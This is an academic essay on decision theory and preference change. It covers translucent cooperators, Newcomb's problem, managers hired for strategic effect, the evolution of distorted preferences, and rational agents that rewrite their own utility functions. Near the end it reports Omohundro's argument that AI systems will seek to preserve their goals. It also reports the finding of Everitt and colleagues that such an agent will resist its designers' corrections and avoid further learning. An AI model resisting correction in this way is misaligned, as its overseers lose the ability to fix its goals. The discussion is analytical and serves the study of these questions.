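Gauthier described real people as translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what they are disposed to do. Suppose a share r of the population are conditional cooperators and the rest always defect. Two conditional cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector has probability q of mistaking him for another cooperator and being exploited.

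Everyone gets at least 1/3 unless someone exploits them. Mutual cooperation adds 1/3 to this, being exploited takes 1/3 away, and exploiting someone adds 2/3. So the expected payoffs are

Conditional cooperator: 1/3 + r × p × 1/3 − (1 − r) × q × 1/3

Defector: 1/3 + r × q × 2/3.

Subtracting 1/3 from both and multiplying by 3, we find that conditional cooperation pays better if

r × p − (1 − r) × q > 2 × r × q.

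Moving the q terms to the right gives r × p > (1 + r) × q, and dividing both sides by r × q gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out Gauthier's general condition, in which u″ is the payoff for mutual cooperation and u′ is the payoff for mutual defection:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

If u″ is 2/3 and u′ is 1/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r, or 1/r − 1. They add up to 1 + 1/r, as derived above. The same condition applies to MacIntosh's agents when they meet each other or defectors, because the payoffs depend on what people do, not why they do it.

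The condition is easier to meet when conditional cooperators are more common. The last column below assumes that people recognise both types equally well, so if they are right with probability a, then p = a and q = 1 − a.

| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 92% |
| 1 in 4 | 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 75% |
| Nearly everyone | 2 | 67% |

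Even when nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, accuracy in reading preferences has to be well above chance, because a defector in such a population has plenty of people to exploit.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds a possibility that Gauthier's calculation leaves out. One conditional cooperator may recognise another without being recognised in return, and so be exploited by accident. With the payoffs used here, this does not change the average gain if p is each cooperator's chance of recognising the other. A conditional cooperator who meets another loses 1/3 with probability p and receives 2/3 with probability p, for an average gain of p × 1/3, as before. With other payoffs, accidental exploitation can change the condition.

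Franssen's main criticism is harder to answer. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one person entering a population that follows simple rules instead of choosing rationally. The calculation treats r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so p/q is 4. Conditional cooperation is then the better choice only if more than a third of the population are conditional cooperators. If a quarter are, each of them would do better as a defector, and if half are, each defector would do better as a conditional cooperator. Rational choice could therefore lead a population to almost universal cooperation or to universal defection, depending on the share of conditional cooperators at the start.

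As Sugden notes, Gauthier accepted that constrained maximisation wouldn't pay in a world of straightforward maximisers. MacIntosh claims that each player has reason to change preferences whether or not others do, but this also fails once players can be wrong about each other. If only Ann has changed, her new ranking is worth q × 1/3 less to her than the old one, because defectors will sometimes fool her.

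Some kinds of readability make a change of preferences unnecessary. Capraro and Halpern (2016) consider players who think the other player may detect their choices. For example, if one player switches to defecting, the other may sense his guilt and defect too. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability b unless she detects a defection, and she detects defections with probability d. Cooperating is worth 2b/3 to the first player, and defecting is worth 1/3 + (1 − d) × 2b/3. He should therefore cooperate if d × b is more than one half, even if he wants only his own gain. In MacIntosh's version, players can read each other's preferences but their choices remain independent, so a player who still wants only his own gain should always defect.

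### Newcomb's problem before the prediction

Greene thinks these cases depend on whether others can reliably predict what a person will do. Reading her preferences is only one way to predict this. He argues that the standard cases in which transparent people do badly by maximising, such as that of farmers who could help each other harvest, have the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969.

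Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, uses a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a psychologist who is very good at predicting people's choices stops a woman and offers her $1,000. He tells her that the previous Friday he predicted whether she would take it. He put $1,000,000 in her bank account if he predicted that she would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept.

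According to causal decision theory, a person should choose an act for what it would cause. Refusing on Monday can't put any money in the account, so the woman should accept, which leaves her $1,000 richer than refusing would, whatever the psychologist did on Friday. According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would give her the best expectations if she learned that she was going to do it. Suppose the psychologist is right 90% of the time, both about people who accept and about people who refuse. Someone who refuses can expect 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000, whereas someone who accepts can expect 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000. So according to evidential decision theory, she should refuse.

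Now suppose she hears about the psychologist on the Wednesday before he makes his prediction. Let P be her present ranking, on which more money is always better. Let Q be the same ranking, except that she prefers to leave the $1,000 when he offers it. If she adopts Q on Wednesday, this will affect what he predicts on Friday. So E(P, Q) is $900,000 and E(P, P) is $101,000, and even a causal decision theorist will agree that she should come to prefer to leave the money. The psychologist doesn't need to be especially accurate. If he is right with probability a, the change pays when

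(2a − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

which is true if a is more than 0.5005.

By Saturday, the psychologist has made his prediction. Let m be the probability that the million is in her account. If she still has P, then E(P, P) = m × 1,000,000 + 1,000 and E(P, Q) = m × 1,000,000. Changing to Q would therefore cost her $1,000 whatever m is, so causal decision theory recommends changing on Wednesday but not on Saturday. If she adopted Q in time, she won't want to change back, because leaving the $1,000 is now best according to Q.

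This result depends on how we understand the probabilities in the self-maximising test. On Saturday, adopting Q might still be good evidence that the million is in her account, since a skilled psychologist might have foreseen the change. If we calculated E(P, Q) from this evidence, then by the test she should change even then.

An example that Greene takes from Andy Egan shows why this would be a mistake. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that smokers often get lung cancer only because an underlying condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. If the condition works by giving people a taste for smoking, losing that taste might be evidence that she doesn't have the condition. But losing it wouldn't protect her, so she would only give up a pleasure. The test should therefore weigh outcomes by how likely the change is to cause them.

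Under causal decision theory, she should also make the change selective. Suppose she learns on Wednesday that two psychologists will make her the same offer next week. Dr Early made his prediction last month, and Dr Late will make his on Friday. Only Dr Late's prediction can still depend on the change, so by P she should come to prefer to leave his $1,000 while still wanting Dr Early's, even though the two offers may look the same to her next week.

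### Seeing the money first

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the psychologist tells the woman, before she decides, whether the million is in her account. If she still prefers more money, she should accept the $1,000 under both causal and evidential decision theory, because refusing is no longer evidence of whether the million is there. The psychologist will usually have predicted this and deposited nothing.

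She can avoid this by changing her preferences before Friday. She will then see that she has the million and refuse the $1,000 because she wants to. But if the psychologist has made a mistake and deposited nothing, she will still refuse the $1,000 and get nothing.

A smaller revision, after which the woman refuses the $1,000 only if the psychologist has deposited the million, could defeat the purpose. She would then refuse if he deposits it and accept if he doesn't, so either prediction would be correct, and his accuracy would no longer give her any reason to expect the million. Ann and Beth face a similar difficulty when each wants to defect if she expects the other to defect. To be sure of influencing the psychologist, the woman may have to become someone who would refuse the $1,000 even after he has given her nothing.

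### The argument from success

People who refuse the $1,000 usually end up much richer than people who accept it. Critics of causal decision theory ask its followers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Defenders sometimes reply that the psychologist rewards irrational people. Greene thinks this is wrong, because the psychologist pays people he expects to refuse, whatever their reasons. If he paid people for being evidential decision theorists, their success wouldn't be evidence of which theory was better. But the prize is open to anyone who would refuse, including a woman whose preferences have changed so that she now wants to refuse.

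MacIntosh can therefore answer part of the argument. Someone who follows causal decision theory and can change her preferences before the prediction will do as well as someone who refuses on principle.

But this doesn't change the original problem. Greene, following the philosopher Christopher Meacham, points out that the acts available to a person partly define a decision problem. If she can bind herself in advance, she faces a different problem from someone who can't, and the same seems true of changing her preferences in advance. A woman who first hears about the psychologist on Monday can do neither in advance. On causal decision theory, she should accept the $1,000, and she will probably find nothing in her account.

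Whether this counts against the theory depends on what we compare. Greene suggests treating the question like an experiment. If we compare acts and hold fixed what the psychologist has already done, everyone who accepts gets $1,000 more than she would have by refusing. But if we compare decision theories and let his predictions vary with the theory people use, those whose theory tells them to refuse do far better. Greene favours comparing theories because he finds it odd that being rational should make it harder to reach one's goals.

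MacIntosh's test compares only the preference rankings that the agent could adopt from now on, so it resembles the comparison of theories on Wednesday and the comparison of acts on Saturday. A causal decision theorist will think this is right, since nothing the woman can do on Saturday will affect the prediction. Greene would reply that people who always choose the plan that was best at the beginning will get the million even if they first hear of it on Monday. MacIntosh would have to accept that they end up richer. He could still say that, unless they have come to want to refuse the $1,000, they are turning down money they would rather have and gaining nothing by it.

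## Company owners who hire managers with other aims

In the cases so far, somebody gains because others respond to what she wants. A company owner can gain this way without changing her own preferences. She cares only about profit, but may make more of it by handing decisions to a manager who cares about something else. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers described it in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd worked out when owners would do it and what would follow in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). Delegation shows how a paradoxical choice situation works without raising the question of whether a person can come to prefer drinking a toxin.

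### One owner hires an aggressive manager

Suppose two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to make without seeing the other's decision. The more they make in total, the lower the price. If their outputs are q1 and q2, the margin (price less unit cost) is 12 − q1 − q2, and the first firm's profit is

(12 − q1 − q2) × q1.

The two factors add up to 12 − q2. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the firm should make (12 − q2)/2 units. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16.

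Now suppose the first owner hires a manager who acts as though unit cost were 3 lower. The manager maximises (15 − q1 − q2) × q1, so he produces (15 − q2)/2. The other firm knows this and still maximises profit, so it produces (12 − q1)/2. The only outputs that satisfy both equations are q1 = 6 and q2 = 3. The margin falls to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9.

The first owner gains only because her rival produces less. If the rival didn't know about the manager and kept producing 4 units, the manager would produce 5.5. The margin would be 2.5 per unit and the owner would earn 13.75, less than the 16 she began with.

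More generally, if the manager acts as though unit cost were s lower, the outputs are 4 + 2s/3 and 4 − s/3, and the owner's profit is

(4 + 2s/3) × (4 − s/3) = 16 + 4s/3 − 2s²/9.

This is highest when s is 3, so a more aggressive manager would cost her money.

An owner can create these incentives through pay. In Vickers's version, the manager's aims include output as well as profit, so the owner could pay a bonus of 3 for each unit. Fershtman and Judd consider pay based on a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If unit cost is 10 and the mixture is 70% profit and 30% revenue, revenue counts in full but costs count only 70%, so the manager treats unit cost as 7. An owner can also hire someone who already has the right inclinations, as in Fershtman and Judd's example of a firm that hires people known to like aggressive advertising because this will make its rivals advertise less.

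Once the rival has settled on 3 units, the owner's most profitable output is 4.5, which would earn her 20.25, so she would like to tell her manager in secret to make less than 6. But if the rival expected this, it would go back to making 4. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts and that firms rarely change them. They also point out that each owner wants her manager's incentives to be common knowledge.

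### When both owners do it

The second owner can hire an aggressive manager too. If the managers act as though unit cost were s1 and s2 lower, the first firm makes 4 + (2s1 − s2)/3 units and the margin is 4 − (s1 + s2)/3. Multiplying these gives the first owner's profit, which is highest when

s1 = 3 − s2/4.

The second owner faces the same calculation, so both choose 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4 and earns 11.52. The table shows the first owner's profit when each owner can hire either this kind of manager or one who maximises profit.

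| First owner's manager | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager acts as though unit cost were 2.4 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 16 | 10.24 |
| Acts as though unit cost were 2.4 lower | 17.92 | 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns more by hiring an aggressive manager, whatever the other does, but when both hire one, they both earn less than if neither had. The self-maximising test can lead to the same result because it is applied with other people's rankings held fixed. Two people who both change their preferences in line with the test can both end up worse off. A ban on hiring aggressive managers would raise each owner's profit by 4.48 if it applied to both, but a ban on only one owner would reduce her profit by 1.28. Customers would lose from the general ban, because total output would fall from 9.6 to 8 and the price would rise.

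The owners might try to avoid the problem by ordering their managers to make exactly 4 units each. A manager with a fixed order won't make less when his rival becomes aggressive, so the other owner gains nothing by hiring an aggressive manager. Fershtman and Judd accept that this would work if the owners knew what demand would be. But owners who don't know need managers who can adjust output to demand, and those managers will also adjust it to their rivals' incentives.

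With n firms, the same calculation gives each a distortion of 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1). This is zero for a monopolist, who has no rival to influence. It is about 1.07 with ten firms and 0.12 with a hundred. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers approach profit maximisation as the number of firms grows.

*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) found that delegation makes firms behave more as if they were in perfect competition when they choose quantities, but more as if they were colluding when they choose prices. Suppose two firms set prices for similar but not identical products, and each sells 20 units, minus its own margin (price minus unit cost), plus two thirds of its rival's margin. If both maximise profit, each has a margin of 15, sells 15 units and earns 225. If both owners choose their managers' incentives, each wants a manager who acts as though unit cost were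 4 higher. The margins then rise to 18, sales fall to 14, and each firm earns 252.

Both owners gain this time because a firm that raises its price leads its rival to do the same. When firms choose quantities instead, a firm that makes more leads its rival to make less, and each owner tries to gain at the other's expense.

### Distorted preferences that others can see

Economists have also asked whether preferences that nobody chose could become common in this way. They assume that people act on their preferences, but that material payoffs determine which preferences spread through inheritance, upbringing or imitation. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, prove that in almost every game of a certain kind, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some degree of the distortion benefits the player. A population in such a game will therefore not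 settle on maximising material payoffs.

In the two-firm example, suppose the first owner's manager acts as though unit cost were lower by s = 0.3. If the rival doesn't respond, the owner loses s²/4, or about 0.02. If the rival does respond, her profit rises from 16 to 16.38. A small departure from the best choice reduces profit very little by itself, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. But the rival's response is roughly proportional to the departure, so it usually affects profit more.

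The theorem doesn't imply that every distortion is beneficial. If a little altruism helps a player in one game, a little spite will normally do harm there, and the reverse may be true in another game. The proof also assumes that players see each other's preferences, that payoffs vary smoothly, and that players choose from a continuous range and have room to move in any direction. Most of MacIntosh's cases involve a choice between two acts, so the proof doesn't cover them. In the toxin case, for example, a woman who disliked nausea slightly less would still pour the toxin away. The theorem does suggest that people often benefit from having aims that differ from their interests, even in situations less contrived than the toxin case.

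In the main example in *What to Maximize If You Must*, people overestimate what they gain from their own efforts. If we use 12 again for the basic return, a person who puts in effort x while the other puts in y receives

(12 − b × y − x) × x,

where b is between −1 and 1. The population converges on overestimating the return by 12b²/(4 + 2b − b²). As b approaches 1, this approaches 2.4, the same distortion that the two owners choose. If b is 0, other people's efforts make no difference and everybody ends up with an accurate view.

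Overconfidence spreads whether b is positive or negative, but its effect on welfare differs. If b is 0.5, people get in each other's way, and overconfidence lowers everyone's payoff from 23.04 to 22.34. If b is −0.5, people help each other, and overconfidence raises everyone's payoff from 64 to 66.64.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, find conditions under which a population settles on the same degree of distortion from a wide range of starting points. They cite evidence that judges, doctors and entrepreneurs, among others, are often overconfident. The model could help explain this, but the evidence doesn't show that people are overconfident because others respond to their overconfidence. No one in the model gives up a preference in order to satisfy it, so the results concern which preferences are useful to have, not whether a person could rationally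 adopt one because it is useful.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) finds that when people can observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable. This seems to conflict with the example of the two aggressive firms, which earn 11.52 each when they could earn 16. The results differ because different preferences can arise in each case. In the overconfidence example, people can differ only in how far they overestimate their returns. If newcomers could instead act like aggressive managers toward everyone else but produce only 3 units each when they met one another, they would earn 11.52 against the others and 18 among themselves, so they would spread.

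*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes invaders of this kind, which mimic the existing population and act efficiently with each other. It adds that such strategies may be harder to learn and carry out than maximising a utility function. If so, a population with simpler, less efficient preferences might survive.

### When preferences are hidden

If nobody can see a distorted preference, it can't change how others act, so it can only hurt the person who has it. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) shows that when preferences are hidden, caring only about one's own material gain is stable in essentially any standard environment, provided the population divides into many subgroups. Dekel and colleagues find that with hidden preferences a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could get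 a higher material payoff by changing only their own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means everyone defects.

The proviso about subgroups matters because people can outdo others by making them worse off. If one of the two firms makes 5 units while the other makes 4, its profit falls from 16 to 15, but its rival's falls to 12. If these two firms were the whole population, the more aggressive one would be more successful, despite having lowered its own profit. In a large population of separate pairs, it would earn less than most firms, which would still be earning 16.

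Real people's preferences are neither fully visible nor fully hidden. Suppose that people in the overconfidence example can't see each other's preferences in a share u of their encounters. As b approaches 1, the distortion that survives approaches

24 × (1 − u)/(10 − u).

This is 2.4 if preferences are always visible, 1.26 if they are hidden half the time, and 0.26 if they are hidden nine times out of ten, so some distortion remains even when preferences are rarely visible.

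Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals the other person's preferences can upset an otherwise stable outcome, even if the signal is rare. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this doesn't happen when the signal reveals almost nothing, however often people receive it. MacIntosh's agents therefore need someone who can occasionally recognize their preferences accurately more than they need many people who can barely recognize them.

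Moral preferences can also survive, even if other people can't see them, when similar people tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that evolution then favours a mixture of self-interest and doing what would be best if everyone did the same. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, suppose that a rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability z. Her average payoff is 2z/3, while defectors who meet each other get 1/3, so cooperators do better if z is more than one half. But this gives an individual no reason to change her preferences unless the change would also affect whom she meets. It might if people can choose their partners, as they do in the general model in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023).

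### Robert Frank on blushing

In 1987, the economist Robert Frank considered what utility function a self-interested person would choose to have. He argued that it is hard to look honest without being honest. If it were easy, such a person would have little reason to acquire a conscience. As Heifetz and colleagues summarise his argument, involuntary reactions such as blushing after a lie can be credible signs of character. They come from the same automatic system that quickens breathing and tenses muscles in an emergency. Someone who could control these reactions could lie undetected, but he might also react too slowly to a predator.

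Heifetz and colleagues add a penalty for deception to their overconfidence example, though they don't model conscience itself. Each person has an actual bias and an apparent one, and their payoff is reduced by c times the square of the difference between the two. The table shows the values the population converges to as b approaches 1.

| Cost of deception, c | Actual bias | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
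| 0.1 | 0.74 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 2.41 |

People always seem more biased than they are. When deception is easy, they mostly pretend, and their real aims stay close to their material interests, but when it is hard, they come to have nearly all the bias they show. Similarly, the teenager who wants a group to accept him has a reason to stop caring about its approval only to the extent that pretending not to care would be difficult or have other drawbacks.

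Even when pretending to be honest is hard, an honest person's blush helps her only if others read it accurately enough. The same is true of conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, who benefit from their disposition only if others can recognize it accurately enough.

### Owners and people who change themselves

Delegation is much easier to defend than a change in one's own preferences because the manager and the owner are different people. The owner keeps her preferences, so there is no question of whether she survives a change in them or has the right kind of reason for a new one. She hires the manager to increase her profit, and he sells more because she pays him to. A leader who hands retaliation over to a machine avoids the same questions. So delegation supports MacIntosh's claim that a person can do better when her own preferences don't guide the later choices, but it doesn't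 show that she could rationally acquire the other preferences herself.

The owner also still judges the firm by its profit. If her rival left the market, the aggressive manager would make 7.5 units and earn her 33.75, whereas a manager who maximised profit would make 6 and earn her 36. She could see this and change his contract. If she had instead run the firm herself and come to value each unit sold as much as 3 of profit, making 7.5 units would be worth 7.5 × (4.5 + 3) = 56.25 to her, and making 6 would be worth 6 × (6 + 3) = 54. She would keep making 7.5 and see no reason to change.

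An owner who still wants only profit will be tempted to overrule her manager once the rival has committed itself to producing less, so she needs a contract that stops her. MacIntosh's answer to this reversion problem is that an owner who had really come to value sales wouldn't be tempted to go back to maximising profit.

But she might be tempted to go further. After her first change, she makes 6 units and the rival makes 3, which is worth 6 × (3 + 3) = 36 by her new ranking. If she came to value each unit sold as much as 7.5 of profit, and the rival could see this, she would make 9 units and the rival 1.5. By her ranking after the first change, this would be worth 9 × (1.5 + 3) = 40.5, so that ranking fails the self-maximising test and she should change again. Her profit would then be 13.5, less than the 16 she earned before the first change.

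An owner who delegates would stop at 3, because she chooses her manager by how much he earns her. A woman who changes her own ranking has to foresee the second step while she still cares only about profit. If she expects to take the second step, she should refuse the first. She could also include in her new ranking a preference for keeping that ranking, which would need a strength of at least 4.5.

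## Agents that refuse to change their preferences

An owner who came to value sales could avoid a second, harmful change by also coming to prefer keeping her new ranking. A critic of MacIntosh might claim that every rational agent prefers from the start to keep her current ranking, and so would never give up a preference in order to satisfy it. A general ban on such changes could also rest on the claim that anyone who maximises will keep her preferences even without this special preference, because her future self will pursue what she wants now only if she still wants it then.

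### Must a rational agent want to keep her preferences?

MacIntosh argues against requiring a preference for keeping one's preferences:

1. If every preference came with an equally strong preference for keeping it, nobody could be in a PCS.
2. PCSs are possible.
3. So a preference doesn't have to come with an equally strong preference for keeping it.

The teenager's case shows why someone might accept the first step. The group's approval is worth 10 to him. No change can raise his probability of approval by more than 1, so he can gain at most 10. If he also loses 10 by giving up his preference for approval, the change can't leave him better off.

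But there are exceptions, because a single change can serve several preferences at once. If the group would certainly accept him after the change and would also find him a summer job worth 8, he could gain up to 18 by giving up a preference he wants to keep with a strength of 10, so he would still be in a PCS.

Wanting to keep one's preferences can also get in the way of keeping them. Suppose a kidnapper enjoys upsetting people and will alter a woman's values only if she minds. Her best way of keeping most of her preferences is to stop caring whether she keeps them. Doing so would gain her nothing only if she insisted on keeping every preference, including the preference for keeping them. These cases weaken MacIntosh's argument, but they are a bigger problem for the ban, because the preference it requires wouldn't prevent every self-undermining change.

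The claim that PCSs are possible can also be challenged. A defender of the ban can agree that people get into PCSs but add that only irrational people do. On this view, the teenager's mistake was to want approval without also wanting to go on wanting it. To answer this, MacIntosh needs to show that a rational agent can be in a PCS. As it stands, his argument begs the question by assuming that one can.

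He can support the stronger claim, though, with the example of the woman in the toxin puzzle on the day before she meets the billionaire. She likes money, hates nausea, and has no opinion about whether she should go on hating nausea. Her preferences are consistent and she acts on them sensibly. The defender has to call her irrational already, even if she never meets a billionaire, but it is hard to see what she is doing wrong.

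The requirement is also hard to derive from means-end reasoning. The woman usually has an instrumental reason to go on hating nausea, since hating it helps her avoid it. But that reason disappears when she could do better by giving up the hatred. Her preference for keeping her preferences would stop her from changing only if it were basic, and the theory of means and ends doesn't specify which basic preferences anyone should have.

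Someone who shares Parfit's view that some things are worth wanting for their own sake could still impose the requirement. But she would have to explain why trivial or bad preferences are worth keeping. A man who is ashamed of his snobbery has no obvious reason to want to remain a snob, and MacIntosh assumes that people can improve their aims.

His life insurance argument doesn't beg the question, but it shows only that some preferences don't include a wish to still have them when they are satisfied.

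### People who do want to stay as they are

MacIntosh allows that a rational person may happen to have a strong preference for keeping her preferences. She may want above all to be true to her present self, or to obey a principle like Kavka's against reducing one's own virtue. She should then refuse to change, and according to MacIntosh she isn't in a PCS. She and a person who accepts the change both do what best satisfies their own preference rankings.

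As in the leader's case, the preference has to be at least as strong as the benefit of changing. For the woman in the toxin puzzle, that benefit is $600,000 on Wapner's figures. If she values staying as she is at only $50,000, she is still in a PCS and should change.

### Rewriting a utility function

An AI system that could rewrite its own program might be able to change its preferences directly, without hypnosis or conditioning. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that it would usually not want to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) summarise his argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. A system is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions work towards the same goal, so any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals.

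Omohundro listed three exceptions himself:

- The system's utility function may be partly about itself. For example, a system might get utility only for the time during which it has some other utility function.
- Storing the utility function may take up so much of the system's resources that it does better to discard part of it.
- The system may need to make a threat credible. It could add a desire for revenge, even when revenge is costly, and show this to an opponent who would otherwise attack.

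The last exception is MacIntosh's deterrence case, so Omohundro's argument doesn't support a ban without exceptions. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow later found that even if we pick an agent's desires at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them. This bias is also compatible with many exceptions.

Everitt and colleagues set out to prove when Omohundro's argument holds. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and then observes something. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the utility function the agent will use next. The agent can choose any utility function.

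They illustrate the problem with an AI agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function rewards winning, but a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. After that, it would have no reason to play well. Suppose its chance of winning the next game is 0.8 if it keeps its utility function and 0.1 if it types the command. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

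| Kind of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will go on choosing as it does now | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking into account how the change will affect its choices | 0.8 | 0.1 |

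The hedonistic agent types the command, much as a novelist might enter the desire machine because she would then want whatever happened. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident and ruin its play. The realistic agent applies the self-maximising test and leaves its utility function alone. The two values in its row are E(P, P) and E(P, Q).

A policy is a rule for choosing acts in every possible situation. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal acts by that function. The agent may still alter itself in harmless ways, such as speeding up its calculations. In a game, it could even adopt a policy that would play terribly after an opening move it never makes.

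Bill Hibbard had already proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assuming that an agent modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption, so their result also covers realistic agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

### Why the theorem fails in a PCS

The main idea of the proof takes only a few lines. Let c(P) be the course of action that is best according to P, and c(Q) the course the agent will follow if it adopts Q. Suppose the world responds only to what the agent does. If V is the value of a course of action as measured by P, then

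E(P, Q) = V(c(Q)) ≤ V(c(P)) = E(P, P).

An agent that keeps P can still do anything it would do after adopting Q. If it would act differently, that is because P ranks some other course at least as high. So it can't gain by switching to Q.

This explains why Everitt and colleagues need to assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it modifies itself. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, which is reasonable if the agent's internal workings have some integrity. They also assume that the agent's utility function gives no value to self-modification or to avoiding it. Their agent therefore keeps its utility function even though it has no preference for keeping it.

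In a PCS, by contrast, the world does respond to the change. Let V(c, R) be the value, measured by P, of following course c when others respond as they would to someone with ranking R. The benefit of changing is then

E(P, Q) − E(P, P) = [V(c(Q), Q) − V(c(Q), P)] − [V(c(P), P) − V(c(Q), P)].

The first bracket is what the agent gains because others respond to Q instead of P. The second is what it loses by acting on Q, and it can't be negative, because c(P) is the best course while others respond to P. Under the theorem's assumption, the first bracket is 0, so changing never benefits the agent. In general, changing benefits the agent whenever the gain from others' responses is larger than the loss from acting on Q.

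The leader's rival will certainly attack if she keeps P and will attack with probability 0.01 if she adopts Q. The attack and the retaliation would each do 50 units of harm.

| Her course of action | The rival responds to | Value by P |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate if attacked | Q | −1 |
| Retaliate if attacked | P | −100 |
| Don't retaliate | P | −50 |

The rival's response gains her 99, and being ready to retaliate loses her 50. The difference is 49, the same benefit as before.

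So a realistic agent will change its utility function in a PCS for the same reason that it keeps the function in other situations. *Model-based Utility Functions* quotes a rule that allows for this. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a hypothetical program, the Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of itself. He concluded that it would rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite was "useful according to the present utility function". Hibbard treats this conclusion as agreeing with his own result, but the rule forbids only changes that the machine hasn't proved useful. A Gödel machine could still acquire a preference for retaliating if it proved that having the preference would prevent enough harm.

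An agent in a PCS also needs to be realistic to avoid changing when it shouldn't. In the earlier example where adopting Q cut the probability of attack only from 0.1 to 0.06, expected harm rose from 5 to 6. An ignorant agent would assume that it still wouldn't retaliate after adopting Q, so it would expect only 0.06 × 50 = 3 units of harm and would make the change.

The theorem also doesn't show that a utility function is worth keeping by any standard other than its own. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers want its utility function to change as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Similarly, Luke might save less money so that his future self can't retire and go fishing.

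### Choices that stop being best once made

Some philosophers think a rational choice should be stable, meaning that making it doesn't undermine the reasons for it. Anders Herlitz rejects any decision method under which choosing the best option can make it no longer the best. He mainly criticises theories about the fair distribution of goods that give weight to the status quo, but we can ask how his condition would apply to preferences.

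The condition would forbid the collector from accepting the offer that requires him to hate marbles. Accepting is best by his original ranking, since it gets him 5 marbles. But once he hates marbles, he would rank declining higher, because it would have left him with none. The condition therefore counts against the preference change itself. MacIntosh would reply, as he does to the objection from prudence, that the collector need not consider a ranking he doesn't yet have.

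In most of the other cases, the condition leaves the agent free to change. Once the woman prefers drinking the toxin, she is still glad she changed, because she has the money and will do something she now wants to do. Her drinking is also stable, since she now prefers it both before and after choosing it. The condition causes more trouble for someone who intends to drink while still preferring not to, because she faces the reversion problem.

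In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) considers options whose expected utility changes when an agent takes them, because taking them changes her beliefs or desires. He starts from the rule that an agent should choose an option that would still have the highest expected utility if she took it. But sometimes several options pass this test, or none do.

In one of Weirich's examples, an accurate predictor has adjusted the payoffs to match what he expects the agent to choose. She gets 1 if she chooses A and he predicted A, 2 if she chooses B and he predicted B, and nothing if he is wrong. Either choice would look best once she had made it, but Weirich thinks B is the rational choice because she gets more from it.

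He therefore proposes a two-step rule. The agent first rules out any option that would make another look better, unless a series of similar comparisons would lead her back to the original option. She then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected utility on the assumption that she takes it.

If the collector has to want exactly 5 marbles, under this rule he should change, because changing looks better by both his current ranking and the new one. If he has to hate marbles, each option makes the other look better, so the rule eliminates neither.

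Whether the collector should then accept depends on which utilities he uses. By his present utilities, accepting is worth 5 and declining 0, so he should accept. By the utilities he would have after each choice, accepting is worth −5, so he should decline. Weirich's formula for this step seems to use present utilities, but all three of Weirich's worked examples involve predictors instead of changed desires, so they don't show whether this reading is right. Either way, the rule doesn't forbid what the collector does after his desires change, because those acts are new decisions that he makes with his new desires.

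### Ahmed's definition of rational choice

In *Rational choice*, Arif Ahmed defines rationality by a different kind of stability. He wants a definition that could persuade an irrational person, by her own standards, that something is wrong with her choices. He asks what she would choose if she could pick directly from all the outcomes available at the start. Her pattern of choices is rational if no sequence of decisions could lead her to a different outcome.

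One of his examples is a party guest who would choose one glass of wine if she could pick directly from none, one and two. But when choosing between any two amounts, she takes the larger. The host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, will offer another. She will end up with either no wine or two glasses, although she could have had one. She has a reason to object to her own choices, and if she foresees the problem, she will accept an offer to limit her to one glass.

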